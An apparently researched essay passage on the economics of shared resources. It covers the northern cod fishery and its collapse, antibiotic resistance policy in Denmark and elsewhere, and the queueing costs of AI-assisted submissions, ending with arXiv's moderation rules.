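Here K is the unfished stock, the most that the ecosystem can support, and R is the growth rate per fish when fish are scarce. Total growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, and slow again near K, where food runs short. It is fastest at half the unfished stock, where it equals RK/4, the largest catch the stock can sustain year after year.

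The yearly catch is

h = q E x

where E is fishing effort, such as the number of boats, and q is the share of the stock that one boat takes in a year. When catch equals growth the stock is steady, at x = K(1 − qE/R).

Suppose the unfished stock is 100,000 tonnes, R is 0.4 and each boat takes a thousandth of the stock a year. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. A boat costs $20,000 a year to run, including what its crew and capital could have earned elsewhere. In the long run:

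| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat (tonnes) | Profit of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80,000 | 6,400 | 80 | $4.8 million |
| 160 | 60,000 | 9,600 | 60 | $6.4 million |
| 200 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50 | $6.0 million |
| 320 | 20,000 | 6,400 | 20 | 0 |

The fleet earns most with 160 boats, but under open access it keeps growing. With 200 boats each owner clears $30,000 a year, so somebody buys a 201st. The new boat lands nearly 50 tonnes a year, but the total long-run catch falls very slightly, so everything it lands comes out of the other boats' catches. Boats keep arriving until a boat's revenue only just covers its costs, which is how UiT's *Bioeconomic equilibriums* (2024) defines the open-access outcome. In the example this happens at 320 boats. Together they land 6,400 tonnes, which 80 boats could have landed from a stock four times as large.

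### Why catch figures mislead

The total catch is a poor guide to the size of the stock, because stocks of 80,000 and 20,000 tonnes can both sustain a catch of 6,400 tonnes a year. It is an even poorer guide while a fishery is expanding. If all 320 boats arrived at an unfished stock, they would land about 32,000 tonnes in the first year, five times the catch they could sustain.

Catch per boat is a better indicator only while q stays the same. In the model it equals qx, so with q fixed it falls in exact proportion to the stock. It is also cheap to collect, because fishing companies keep records anyway, whereas a research survey needs a ship and years of repeated voyages. But boat owners spend money to raise q. If better sonar and nets double q while the stock falls from 60,000 tonnes to 30,000, each boat still lands 60 tonnes, and catch per boat doesn't show the decline. Better gear also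 deepens the decline, because it makes a thinner stock worth fishing. In the example, doubling q halves the open-access stock from 20,000 tonnes to 10,000.

Even if fishing gear doesn't change, catchability (q) can rise as fish become scarce, because crews go where the fish still are. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* examined research trawls off Newfoundland and Labrador between 1981 and 1992. The share of trawls that caught less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% to 97%, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. Yet the share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, when it dropped to zero. A crew that could find those dense patches of cod would have noticed little change until the patches disappeared.

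This also removes a safeguard in the model. With q fixed, boats stop coming at 20,000 tonnes because fishing no longer pays, so some fish survive. Herring swim in dense shoals, so they can remain profitable to catch when few are left. Bjorndal and Conrad (1987), in *The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery*, fitted several versions of an open-access model to North Sea herring from 1963 to 1977. They concluded that closing the fishery at the end of the 1977 season had saved the stock from possible extinction.

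### Northern cod before the moratorium

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign fleets took most of that catch.

*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, is the department's own account of what went wrong, published a year before the fishery closed. The first international rules mostly regulated the mesh size of nets, in the belief that the stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. Catch limits followed in the early 1970s, but from 1973 to 1976 they were higher than the actual catch and so did not restrict it. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. Canada, which had taken control of the waters out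 to 200 nautical miles in 1977, cut the foreign share and set out to rebuild the spawning stock (the mature fish) to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes.

Scientists estimated the stock from the ages of the fish in the catch, but needed another source to pin down the most recent years. They had commercial catch rates and a research survey, and the survey always gave the lower figure. They usually chose a number midway between the two. Baird and colleagues acknowledge that there was no justification for giving either source more weight. Splitting the difference makes sense if both sources err at random, but commercial catch rates were drifting upwards. They more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Some of that increase reflected real growth in the stock, which a later reconstruction puts at about 2.5-fold from the mid-1970s to 1984. Baird and colleagues attribute part of the rest to a more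 efficient fleet.

In 1986 the survey misled the scientists too. It found far more cod than before, which brought the two sources closer together. The scientists already had reasons to distrust the low results of 1984 and 1985, because the water had been unusually cold and the survey had also found fewer flatfish of species that few boats fished for. So they gave the 1986 result a lot of weight, and in 1987 estimated that there were about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four or over. By 1990 they thought the true figure for 1986 had been about 60% of their earlier estimate.

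They began to recognise the error in the autumn of 1988. Early in 1989, a new assessment implied that fishing at Canada's target rate would mean a catch of 125,000 tonnes. Canada set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which the assessment suggested would only keep the stock from shrinking that year, and boats reported catching about 250,000. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, nearly four years after the first clear warning. Khetan and colleagues report that the stock was by then at 7% of earlier levels. About 30,000 people in Newfoundland had been preparing to work in the industry that summer.

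Researchers disagree about how much the catch rates mattered. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the historical stock from survey data alone and compared the result with estimates that used both survey data and catch rates. Catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This finding is compatible with the account by Baird and colleagues, who also blame short data series, an overly subjective method and the odd 1986 survey. It weakens the popular story that one bad indicator caused the collapse.

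Researchers also disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. Government biologists initially concluded that deaths from natural causes had soared. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, pointed out that this analysis assumed the survey's errors were independent of one another, and built a statistical model to test the conclusion. The department's 2026 assessment still estimates that natural deaths peaked around 1992–94, at a rate that would kill about 92% of cod aged five and over in a year. The water was extremely cold, and stocks of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. However, the same assessment estimates that fishing killed more of these cod than natural causes did through most of the 1950s to the 1980s. As with drought and ploughing on the Plains, both causes probably contributed, and heavy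 fishing would have left the stock less able to withstand bad conditions.

### The stock in 2026 and the shifting baseline

The moratorium lasted 32 years, although small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years. The stock recovered far more slowly than the simple model would suggest. With the growth rate in the example above, an unfished stock at 7% of its maximum would get back to half in about six and a half years. The model leaves out thresholds and capelin, so a stock in it always recovers promptly once fishing stops.

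Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026 (95% confidence interval: 423,000 to 696,000). That is 2.3 times the limit below which the department considers a stock to be in a "Critical Zone". The "Healthy Zone" begins at twice the limit, roughly 475,000 tonnes, and the department estimates a 70% probability that the stock is in it.

In the late 1970s Canada was aiming for at least 1.2 million tonnes. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The department warns that it has lowered its reference points as estimates of the stock's productivity changed, and that as a result the stock's perceived status has tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone".

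In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for a related problem. Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there, so a long decline looks like a series of small ones. Unlike that kind of forgetting, the revisions to the cod thresholds are deliberate and documented. The lower baseline is right if the ocean can no longer support as many cod as it once did; otherwise, managers may declare the recovery complete too early.

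Commercial quotas have risen quickly since the reopening, from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026 (SeafoodSource, *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*). The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) describes the latest decision as part of a "science-based approach". The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had recommended keeping total removals at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes, partly because nobody comprehensively monitors recreational catches. The department projects that with removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, close to what the new quota implies, the stock has a 60% chance of being in the Healthy Zone in 2029 and a 44% chance of being smaller than it is now.

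The data conflict again. Fishers are returning fewer tags from marked cod than the size of the catch would suggest. Taken at face value, this means that fishing kills a smaller share of the stock, and that the stock is larger, than the surveys and reported catches indicate. This time the scientists have excluded the more optimistic data, the tagging data from 2020 onwards, until they can explain the discrepancy.

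### Catch limits set by rule

Canada had a target fishing rate in 1989, but could set it aside once the resulting catch limit became painful. A harvest control rule is a stronger commitment, because managers agree in advance on a formula that turns each new estimate of the stock into a catch limit. It works as a trigger rule that applies every year, and a regulator could copy it for AI only by measuring the damage as regularly.

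For the example fishery, a rule might forbid fishing when the stock is below 20,000 tonnes, allow a catch of 20% of the stock when it is above 50,000, and raise the percentage linearly from zero to 20% in between. At 35,000 tonnes, boats could take 10%, or 3,500 tonnes. The stock would grow by 9,100 tonnes that year, more than the catch, so it would recover.

But suppose the scientists make the same error as in 1987, and the true stock is only 60% of their estimate. They would report about 58,000 tonnes when there were 35,000. The rule would allow a catch of nearly 11,700 tonnes, a third of all the fish, and the stock would shrink even though everyone obeyed the rule. Such a rule stops ministers from haggling over the limit, but it doesn't correct errors in the stock estimate.

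Practice varies even within Canada. For cod off Newfoundland's south coast, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) reports that the department has adopted a procedure to inform the yearly limit as part of a rebuilding plan. For northern cod, the department has still not defined a maximum fishing rate or a target stock size.

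### How far managed stocks have recovered

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) provides the broadest evidence that management works. It covers trends in the stocks that scientists formally assess, which provide about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the proposed targets. Hilborn and colleagues found that harvest rates were three times as high in regions with less developed management as in intensively managed regions, and that fish were about half as abundant.

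Whether assessed fish stocks have recovered on average depends on how the average is calculated. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) calculated the global average in ten plausible ways, such as weighting large stocks more heavily or counting all stocks equally. Six of the ten supported the claim of recovery. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their target.

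A more basic objection is that the assessments themselves may be wrong. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared scientists' original estimates for 230 stocks with estimates for the same years from the most recent assessments, since later assessments have more data. The original estimates of stock size relative to its historical maximum were too high by 11.5% on average. For collapsed stocks they were about twice the later figure after 14 years of hindsight, while for the healthiest stocks they were somewhat too low. The error was concentrated in the final year of each assessment, the one that matters for setting the catch, so a flat trend could look like an upturn, which Edgar and colleagues call a "phantom recovery". After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather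 than 13.

The difference between collapsed and healthy stocks may come partly from how Edgar and colleagues sorted them. They classified each stock by its latest assessment, so a stock whose estimate scientists had just revised downwards was more likely to be classed as overfished. They got similar results using each stock's status five years earlier, but that status also came from the latest assessment. The average bias of 11.5% does not depend on the sorting. Hilborn, quoted by Saving Seafood (2024), responded that many of the remedies Edgar and colleagues propose are already in place.

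An error of that size is too small to explain a threefold difference in harvest rates. It seems fairly well established that stocks do better where governments measure them and enforce limits, though those governments also tend to be richer. It is much less certain how far the most depleted stocks have recovered. *Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024) recommends that managers in doubt use the lower end of the confidence interval. For northern cod in 2026, that would put the stock at 1.4 times the limit instead of 2.3, and it would no longer count as healthy.

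### Tradable shares

Under a limit on the total catch, each crew still has a reason to race the others for fish and to lobby for a higher limit next year. *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics* recounts how Gordon's argument eventually led governments to create private rights to fish. The usual form is the individual transferable quota, a fixed share of each year's limit that its holder can sell. Someone with 1% of the quota gets 1% of any future increase, and the share is worth more if the stock is healthy, so the holder has less reason to race and more reason to support a cautious limit. But a 1% holder who secretly catches more than the quota allows keeps all the proceeds and bears only about 1% of the damage, so the system still needs inspectors.

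*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) tested whether tradable quotas prevent collapse, using data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted such quotas. A fishery counted as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its earlier maximum. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries met that definition, and the proportion was about half as high among fisheries with tradable quotas as among the rest.

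Governments may have introduced quotas in fisheries that were already in better shape, so Costello and colleagues compared quota fisheries with similar ones in the same ecosystem, genus or species, and each fishery with itself over time. In the matched comparisons, quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in collapse, and each further year under quotas lowered the probability by another 0.4 to 0.5 points. The yearly effect is the better evidence, because starting in better shape would not produce it. It roughly cancelled the upward trend in collapse of 0.54 points a year in other fisheries. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

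That projection relies on strong assumptions. Quotas were concentrated in places such as Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska, which could pay for surveys and inspectors. Each quota system also divides a scientifically determined total catch limit into shares, while many of the comparison fisheries may have had no effective limit at all. Matching fisheries by species or ecosystem doesn't separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the limit. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) examined bottom-dwelling fish along the west coast of North America, where managers generally set and enforced limits. Individual quotas made little overall difference to the state of the stocks there, and neither did harvest control rules. Enforced limits may therefore explain most of the benefit attributed to quotas.

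Measuring collapse by catch is also crude. By that definition northern cod was still collapsed in 2025, because the reported catch was 28,245 tonnes against the peak of 810,000, even though the department considers the stock healthy. Costello and colleagues argue that such false alarms make their test conservative. The measure also misses stocks that shrink while boats keep landing plenty of fish.

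A government that creates tradable shares, whether in fish or in some kind of AI use, has to decide who gets them first. Fisheries have often given them free to boat owners in proportion to past catches. Deckhands and fish-plant workers receive nothing, and newcomers have to buy shares. Before introducing quotas in 1986, New Zealand removed part-time fishers, many of them Māori, from the industry. A legal settlement in 1992 gave Māori quota and a stake in a large fishing company. Iceland based its shares on catches from the early 1980s. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the country had discriminated against two fishermen who could fish only by paying people who had received quota for free.

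Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* assigns 70% of the northern cod catch limit to inshore boats under 65 feet and 19% to offshore vessels over 100 feet. The Nunatsiavut Government, the Innu Nation and the NunatuKavut Community Council, which represent Indigenous people in Labrador, receive 3.33% each.

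## Antibiotic resistance: when even correct use has a shared cost

The effectiveness of antibiotics is a shared stock, like northern cod, and even a treatment that saves a life can deplete it a little. Canada could keep the cod fishery largely closed for 32 years because people had other things to eat, but no government could suspend antibiotics that way, because patients would die of infections that doctors can now cure in a week.

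### How a correct dose favours resistant bacteria

Using an antibiotic makes it less effective in the future mainly by changing which bacteria survive. Suppose a patient carries a million bacteria of some species, and ten of them have a gene that protects them from the drug. A course of treatment kills 99.9% of the unprotected bacteria and none of the ten. About 1,000 unprotected bacteria remain, so the resistant share has risen from one in 100,000 to about one in 100.

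The patient recovers, and the survivors multiply until there are a million again, of which roughly 10,000 are resistant. If the patient later needs the same drug for another infection, about 1,000 susceptible bacteria survive the second course alongside the 10,000 resistant ones, so nine in ten are now resistant. Some of the resistant bacteria spread to other people, and some pass copies of the gene to other bacteria on mobile pieces of DNA. When a stranger catches a resistant infection years later, the drug may not work.

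The example assumes that resistant bacteria grow as fast as susceptible ones. But carrying a resistance gene often slows growth, so the resistant share tends to fall once people stop using a drug. This is how the drug's effectiveness recovers, though often slowly and incompletely.

Unnecessary prescriptions make antibiotic resistance worse but do not account for all of it. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, cite an estimate that 43% of antibiotic prescriptions at US outpatient visits in 2015 were inappropriate or had no documented justification. The other 57% also favoured resistant bacteria. A prescription for blood poisoning resembles a deployment by one of the 400 firms that gained 50 each in the earlier example, because the benefit far exceeds the shared damage. The same prescription for a cold does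 similar damage for no benefit, because colds are caused by viruses. A sensible policy tries to prevent antibiotic prescriptions for colds without discouraging those for blood poisoning.

Weldon and colleagues note that scientists can't yet say exactly how much each use reduces a drug's future effectiveness, so a government that wanted to charge for that damage would not know what to charge.

### Deaths and laboratory results

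The newest global estimate, from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues' *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), is that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million. The smaller figure counts people who would have lived if their infections had been susceptible to the drugs. The larger one counts everyone who died of a resistant infection, including people whom a working drug might not have saved. Both figures come from statistical models that use data from elsewhere to estimate deaths in countries with few records.

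The World Health Organization (WHO) collects laboratory results through a programme called GLASS. A doctor sends a sample of blood or urine to a laboratory, which grows the bacteria, exposes them to several drugs and records which drugs still work. A country that can't cover every hospital may rely on sentinel hospitals, a selected group that reports regularly. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections.

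About one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The share is much higher for some combinations of bacterium and drug. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a review of the field, gives global rates of resistance to third-generation cephalosporins, which doctors often use for serious infections, of 44.8% for *E. coli* and 55.2% for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations that GLASS, WHO's surveillance system, tracks.

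Coverage is poor, however. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48% of countries sent GLASS no data for 2023, and that about half of the countries that did send data lacked the systems to produce reliable figures. Where tests are scarce, doctors may order one only after the first drug has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is. The reported rate of one in three for South-East Asia, double the world average, may therefore partly reflect who gets tested. As with commercial catch rates for cod, the data that are easiest to collect come from an unrepresentative sample.

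### Denmark's paired records of use and resistance

Resistance figures alone can't show what caused a change. In September 1995 Denmark set up DANMAP, a national programme that tracks both antibiotic use and resistance in people, farm animals and food. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the first continuous programme of its kind.

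DANMAP takes bacteria from healthy animals at slaughter, from meat on sale and from patients' samples. In 2002 it added healthy volunteers. VetStat, a database of veterinary medicine use, records the farm, the species and age group of the animals, the disease and the prescribing vet for each medicine. Researchers can therefore check whether resistance falls where use has fallen. Anyone trying to trace a cumulative harm to AI would need similar data on both use and effect.

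The programme grew out of a dispute over avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Avoparcin is chemically related to vancomycin, which was then one of the few drugs that still worked against some resistant hospital infections. In 1993 researchers in Britain reported vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a kind of gut bacteria, outside hospitals. Nobody had treated farm animals with vancomycin, so avoparcin was the suspected cause. Danish researchers then found the same bacteria in Denmark, and the country's agriculture minister banned avoparcin in May 1995. The European Union banned it in 1997.

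### What happened after the avoparcin ban

*Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* reports that vancomycin-resistant enterococci in broiler chickens fell from 80% to 2% between 1995 and 2010, and Hammerum and colleagues report that the share was already below 3% in 2005. *Relations between the consumption of antimicrobial growth promoters* cites a Dutch study in which resistance in broilers fell within two years, from 80% in 1997 to 31% in 1999, after the EU had suspended avoparcin.

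In Danish pigs, vancomycin resistance barely changed for the first few years after the avoparcin ban. Nearly all the resistant enterococci in pigs belonged to one strain, which carried its vancomycin-resistance gene on the same piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to macrolides, another family of antibiotics. Farmers were still giving pigs a macrolide called tylosin, so each dose also favoured the bacteria that resisted vancomycin. The use of tylosin to promote growth dropped sharply in 1998, and vancomycin resistance declined in 1999 and 2000. Without data on both drugs, an official could easily have concluded that the ban had failed in pigs.

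The ban did not reduce the total use of growth promoters either. Farmers could switch to others, and the total kept rising until 1998, when Danish producers voluntarily stopped using growth promoters in broilers and in pigs nearing slaughter.

Resistance never disappeared completely. *Persistence of Vancomycin Resistance in Multiple Clones of Enterococcus faecium* (Bortolaia, Mander and colleagues, 2015) found it in 47 of 100 broiler flocks fifteen years after the ban. This is compatible with DANMAP's figure of 2%, because DANMAP measures what share of the ordinary bacteria from each sample is resistant, whereas the 2015 study used a selective method that detects even a few resistant bacteria in a flock. Continued use of tetracycline explained only part of the persistence. If farmers resumed using avoparcin, resistance could probably return much faster than it first emerged.

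The benefit to human health is harder to show. WHO (2003) reviewed the Danish policy and found that resistance to growth promoters had rarely caused clinical problems in people there, before or after the drugs were withdrawn. The policy's main aim was to reduce the reservoir of resistance in animals before such problems arose. Data on healthy people were also sparse. *The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* opposes the bans. It argues that human infections with vancomycin-resistant enterococci increased in Europe afterwards, probably because hospitals were using more vancomycin, and that diarrhoea and deaths increased among young pigs without the growth promoters.

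Hospital infections might have increased more without the ban, so their increase doesn't show that it was useless. The evidence on animal health is also uncertain. In a joint opinion, the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, EMA and EFSA, describe the studies of withdrawal as limited and biased, partly because herds' earlier exposure had already changed their immunity and bacteria. The Danish data are therefore strong evidence that withdrawing a drug reduces resistance in animals, but only weak evidence that doing so saved patients.

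The response was slow even though growth promotion was the easiest use to give up. A British government committee recommended in 1969 that farmers stop using medically important antibiotics to make livestock grow faster. The EU ended all use of antibiotic growth promoters on 1 January 2006, 37 years later.

### Limits on treatment in farm animals

Sick animals still need treatment, so a complete ban isn't an option there. In 2010 Denmark introduced the Yellow Card scheme, under which the authorities set a threshold for antibiotic use on each pig farm according to its size (Duarte, Pessoa and colleagues, 2025, in *Summary DANMAP 2024*). If a farm's average use over nine months exceeds the threshold, they can order the owner to get below it within another nine months. Since 2016, a dose of tetracycline has counted as 1.5 doses, and a dose of a fluoroquinolone or cephalosporin, which are critically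 important in human medicine, has counted as ten. This discourages farmers from meeting the limit by switching to these drugs.

The scheme has had a modest effect on total antibiotic use. On an average day, about 3.7% of Danish pigs were receiving antibiotics in 2010, compared with 3.3% in 2024. The government has also repeatedly postponed its targets, moving the deadline for a 15% cut in antibiotic use in pigs from 2018 to 2019, and the deadline for a series of 2% yearly cuts from 2022 to 2023. The current target is an 8% cut by the end of 2027.

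Antibiotic use in Danish pigs rose by 2% in 2025 to 74.88 tonnes, the third yearly increase in a row, according to Dyrenes Beskyttelse's *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), a press release from an animal-welfare group that cites the latest DANMAP report. B.T.'s *Højt forbrug af antibiotika i svinestalde bliver taget op af grisefirepart* (2026) reports that the industry says it can reach the 2027 target a year early. One possible reason for the increase is the EU's 2022 ban on medicinal zinc oxide, which farmers had used to prevent diarrhoea in newly weaned piglets. If so, a rule that protected one shared resource put more pressure on another, the effectiveness of antibiotics.

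The Netherlands made a much larger cut. In 2010 its government told livestock farmers to halve their antibiotic use from 2009 levels by 2013. Farms had to register what they used so that inspectors could compare them, and sales fell by more than half. But Dutch farmers had been among the heaviest users in Europe, so they had more unnecessary use to cut. Across the EU, the long decline in sales may now be ending. Sales for food animals rose by 5% in 2024, according to European Medicines Agency figures reprinted by the livestock news site 3tres3 (2025).

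### Feedback to doctors

Prescribers are mostly willing to use fewer antibiotics in principle, but each sees the problem in only a few patients. Telling them about the wider problem has had mixed results. Hammerum and colleagues list six problems in DANMAP's findings that each led to a notice in a national newsletter for prescribers. The notice about rising macrolide resistance in the bacteria that cause pneumonia had an effect. Three others did not, and the use of antibiotics overall, of newer broad-spectrum drugs and of ciprofloxacin kept rising. It was too early to judge the last two, which concerned infections that travellers brought home and the spread of MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus that doctors also had to start reporting.

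Feedback on a doctor's own prescribing has stronger evidence behind it, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In 2014 England's chief medical officer wrote to half of 1,581 high-prescribing practices, chosen at random, and told their doctors that 80% of practices in the area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head. Hallsworth and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2016 that these practices prescribed 3.3% less over the next six months than practices that received no letter. The effect was small, but letters cost almost nothing. Hemkens and colleagues (2017) found no overall reduction when they gave Swiss family doctors similar feedback every quarter. Both trials measured prescriptions, so they can't show how much resistance the feedback prevented.

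### Paying for new drugs without rewarding sales

The stock of working antibiotics, unlike stocks of fish or soil, can grow through invention, but few companies try to develop new ones. Weldon and colleagues report that regulators approved only 12 new antibiotics between 2017 and 2021, ten of them in classes to which bacteria already had some resistance.

Careful use is part of the reason. A company normally earns in proportion to its sales, but doctors ought to keep a new antibiotic in reserve for patients nothing else can cure. The more sparingly they use it, the less its developer earns. If the company promotes the drug widely to recover its costs, resistance develops faster.

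A government can separate a drug company's income from its sales by paying a fixed yearly fee for access to the drug. In 2022 the health service in England began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two recent antibiotics, however many patients received them. This removes the company's incentive to oversell in England. But both drugs already existed, so it isn't yet clear from these payments whether such fees bring new ones to market. A fee from one country also covers only a small part of what a drug costs to develop.

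### Nine problems instead of one

Many writers describe antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons, like Hardin's pasture. Weldon and colleagues agree that this describes the use of existing drugs, but they identify nine separate collective action problems and argue that these have different remedies.

They illustrate each type with a game between two players. The commons dilemma resembles the choice facing the thousand firms. Each player does better by using antibiotics freely, whatever the other does, so only some limit on both will help.

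Developing a new drug poses a different problem, which a cap on use would not solve. Suppose the drug is worth 5 to each of two countries and costs 1 to whichever country funds it. If neither pays, both get 0. A country that pays ends up with 4, but it gets the full 5 if the other pays instead, so each may wait for the other. Weldon and colleagues call this a volunteer's dilemma.

In a weakest link problem, effort is wasted unless everyone makes it. Two countries that both prevent infections get a payoff of 2 each, but a country that works hard alone gets 0, less than the 1 it would get by making little effort. Here the obstacle may be poverty, and the remedy is to pay for clinics and laboratories in countries that can't afford them.

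| Type of problem | Where it arises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | Use of existing drugs | Limits on use |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Developing new drugs; developing new tests, surveillance tools and alternative treatments | Shared funding |
| Weakest link | Access to drugs; access to tests; surveillance; infection prevention | Help for countries that lack the means |
| Coordination, and "stag hunt" where switching is costly | Common methods for surveillance data | Agreed standards, with help for those who must switch |

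Denmark's recent figures illustrate how resistance can enter a country from abroad. The number of patients found to carry bacteria that can break down carbapenems, often drugs of last resort, rose from 99 in 2016 to 591 in 2025. Jyllands-Posten's *Flere danske patienter får påvist resistente bakterier* (2026) reports that the cases come from both foreign travel and spread within Danish hospitals. Imported food is another route. Resistance to an important group of cephalosporins stayed below 5% in Danish chicken meat in 2024 but rose by 21 percentage points in imported poultry, according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025).

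The analysis is useful mainly because it explains why progress on one problem can make another worse. Conservation shrinks the market for new drugs, for instance, and careless expansion of access undermines conservation. The categories are less certain than they appear in the table, because the payoffs are illustrative, not measured, and changing them can change the type of problem. If a new antibiotic cost more than it was worth to any single country, none would fund it alone, and several would have to commit money together. Weldon and colleagues also do not test whether policies that match their categories work better than those that don't.

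### Too little access and weak targets

Many people still die because they can't get antibiotics. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7 million people die each year of infections that existing drugs could treat. That is several times the number of deaths that resistance causes, although the estimates use different methods. Poor access can also speed up resistance, because untreated infections spread, and weak or interrupted doses kill only the most susceptible bacteria. A uniform worldwide cut in antibiotic use would be a mistake, since some countries need to use more.

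This makes it hard for governments to agree on a single number. In a 2024 United Nations declaration, they set a goal of reducing deaths associated with resistance by 10% from 2019 levels by 2030. They set no figure for farms, after negotiators dropped a proposed cut of at least 30%. The declaration is not binding, and many countries could not show whether they were meeting it. According to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries have national plans, but only 22% of countries report that theirs is funded and fully carried out. Just over half have systems to monitor use and track resistance, and 36% have a properly equipped national reference laboratory.

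Richer governments are also missing their targets. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Högberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has made some progress on reducing consumption but has yet to meet most of its five targets. Denmark's 2025 plan for human medicine replaced fixed numerical goals with indicators that should move in the right direction.

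## AI-written submissions and the institutions that must read them

Journals, employers and complaints offices depend on people to read what strangers send in. These readers' time is a shared resource, but unlike fish stocks or effective antibiotics, it renews every week no matter how much was used the week before. Volunteer readers may also quit, and readers may no longer be able to learn much about senders from their submissions. Both of these losses can last longer.

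The effort of writing a submission used to deter people who had little chance of success. Suppose a tailored job application takes three hours, and getting the job is worth up to 60 hours of work to the applicant. Applying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 5%. If an AI system cuts the work to three minutes, applying makes sense at any chance above one in 1,200. More applications arrive, and applying no longer shows that someone thought they had a real chance.

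Nobody in this scenario has lied or broken a rule. Some of the extra applications are also a gain, because the old barrier kept out capable people who write slowly or in a second language.

### How a small rise in arrivals causes a long wait

Suppose an office can read 100 items in a 40-hour week. Items arrive at random moments, and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to answer, in weeks, is

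wait = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

When arrivals rise by 19%, from 80 to 95 a week, the wait quadruples from 1/20 of a week (two working hours) to 1/5 of a week (eight hours). The office then has only a twentieth of its time free to catch up after a busy spell, down from a fifth.

| Arrivals per week | Average wait | Waiting that one more weekly item adds for all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 hours | 8 hours |
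| 90 | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| 95 | 8 hours | 190 hours |

The last column shows the externality. The sender of the 96th item waits ten hours for an answer and adds 190 hours to everyone else's combined wait. The same item would have added about eight hours when the office was less busy.

Above 100 arrivals a week, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. At 110 a week, the backlog grows by ten items a week and reaches 520 after a year. If arrivals then fell back to 80 and the office kept its readers, it would take 26 weeks to clear the backlog.

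### arXiv's cap on papers

arXiv is a free server where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each one before it appears. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so it took eight years to double. By September 2026 the figure was 40,363, nearly another doubling in two years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's own announcement of its new limit, adds that the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

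Part of this growth is useful work, since AI also helps researchers analyse data and write code. But arXiv reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", and more cases where authors split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, that a relatively small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Because a few authors cause more of the damage here than in the case of the thousand firms, a rule aimed at heavy users could prevent more of it.

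arXiv had already tried several other rules:

- In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere.
- In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had once been enough.
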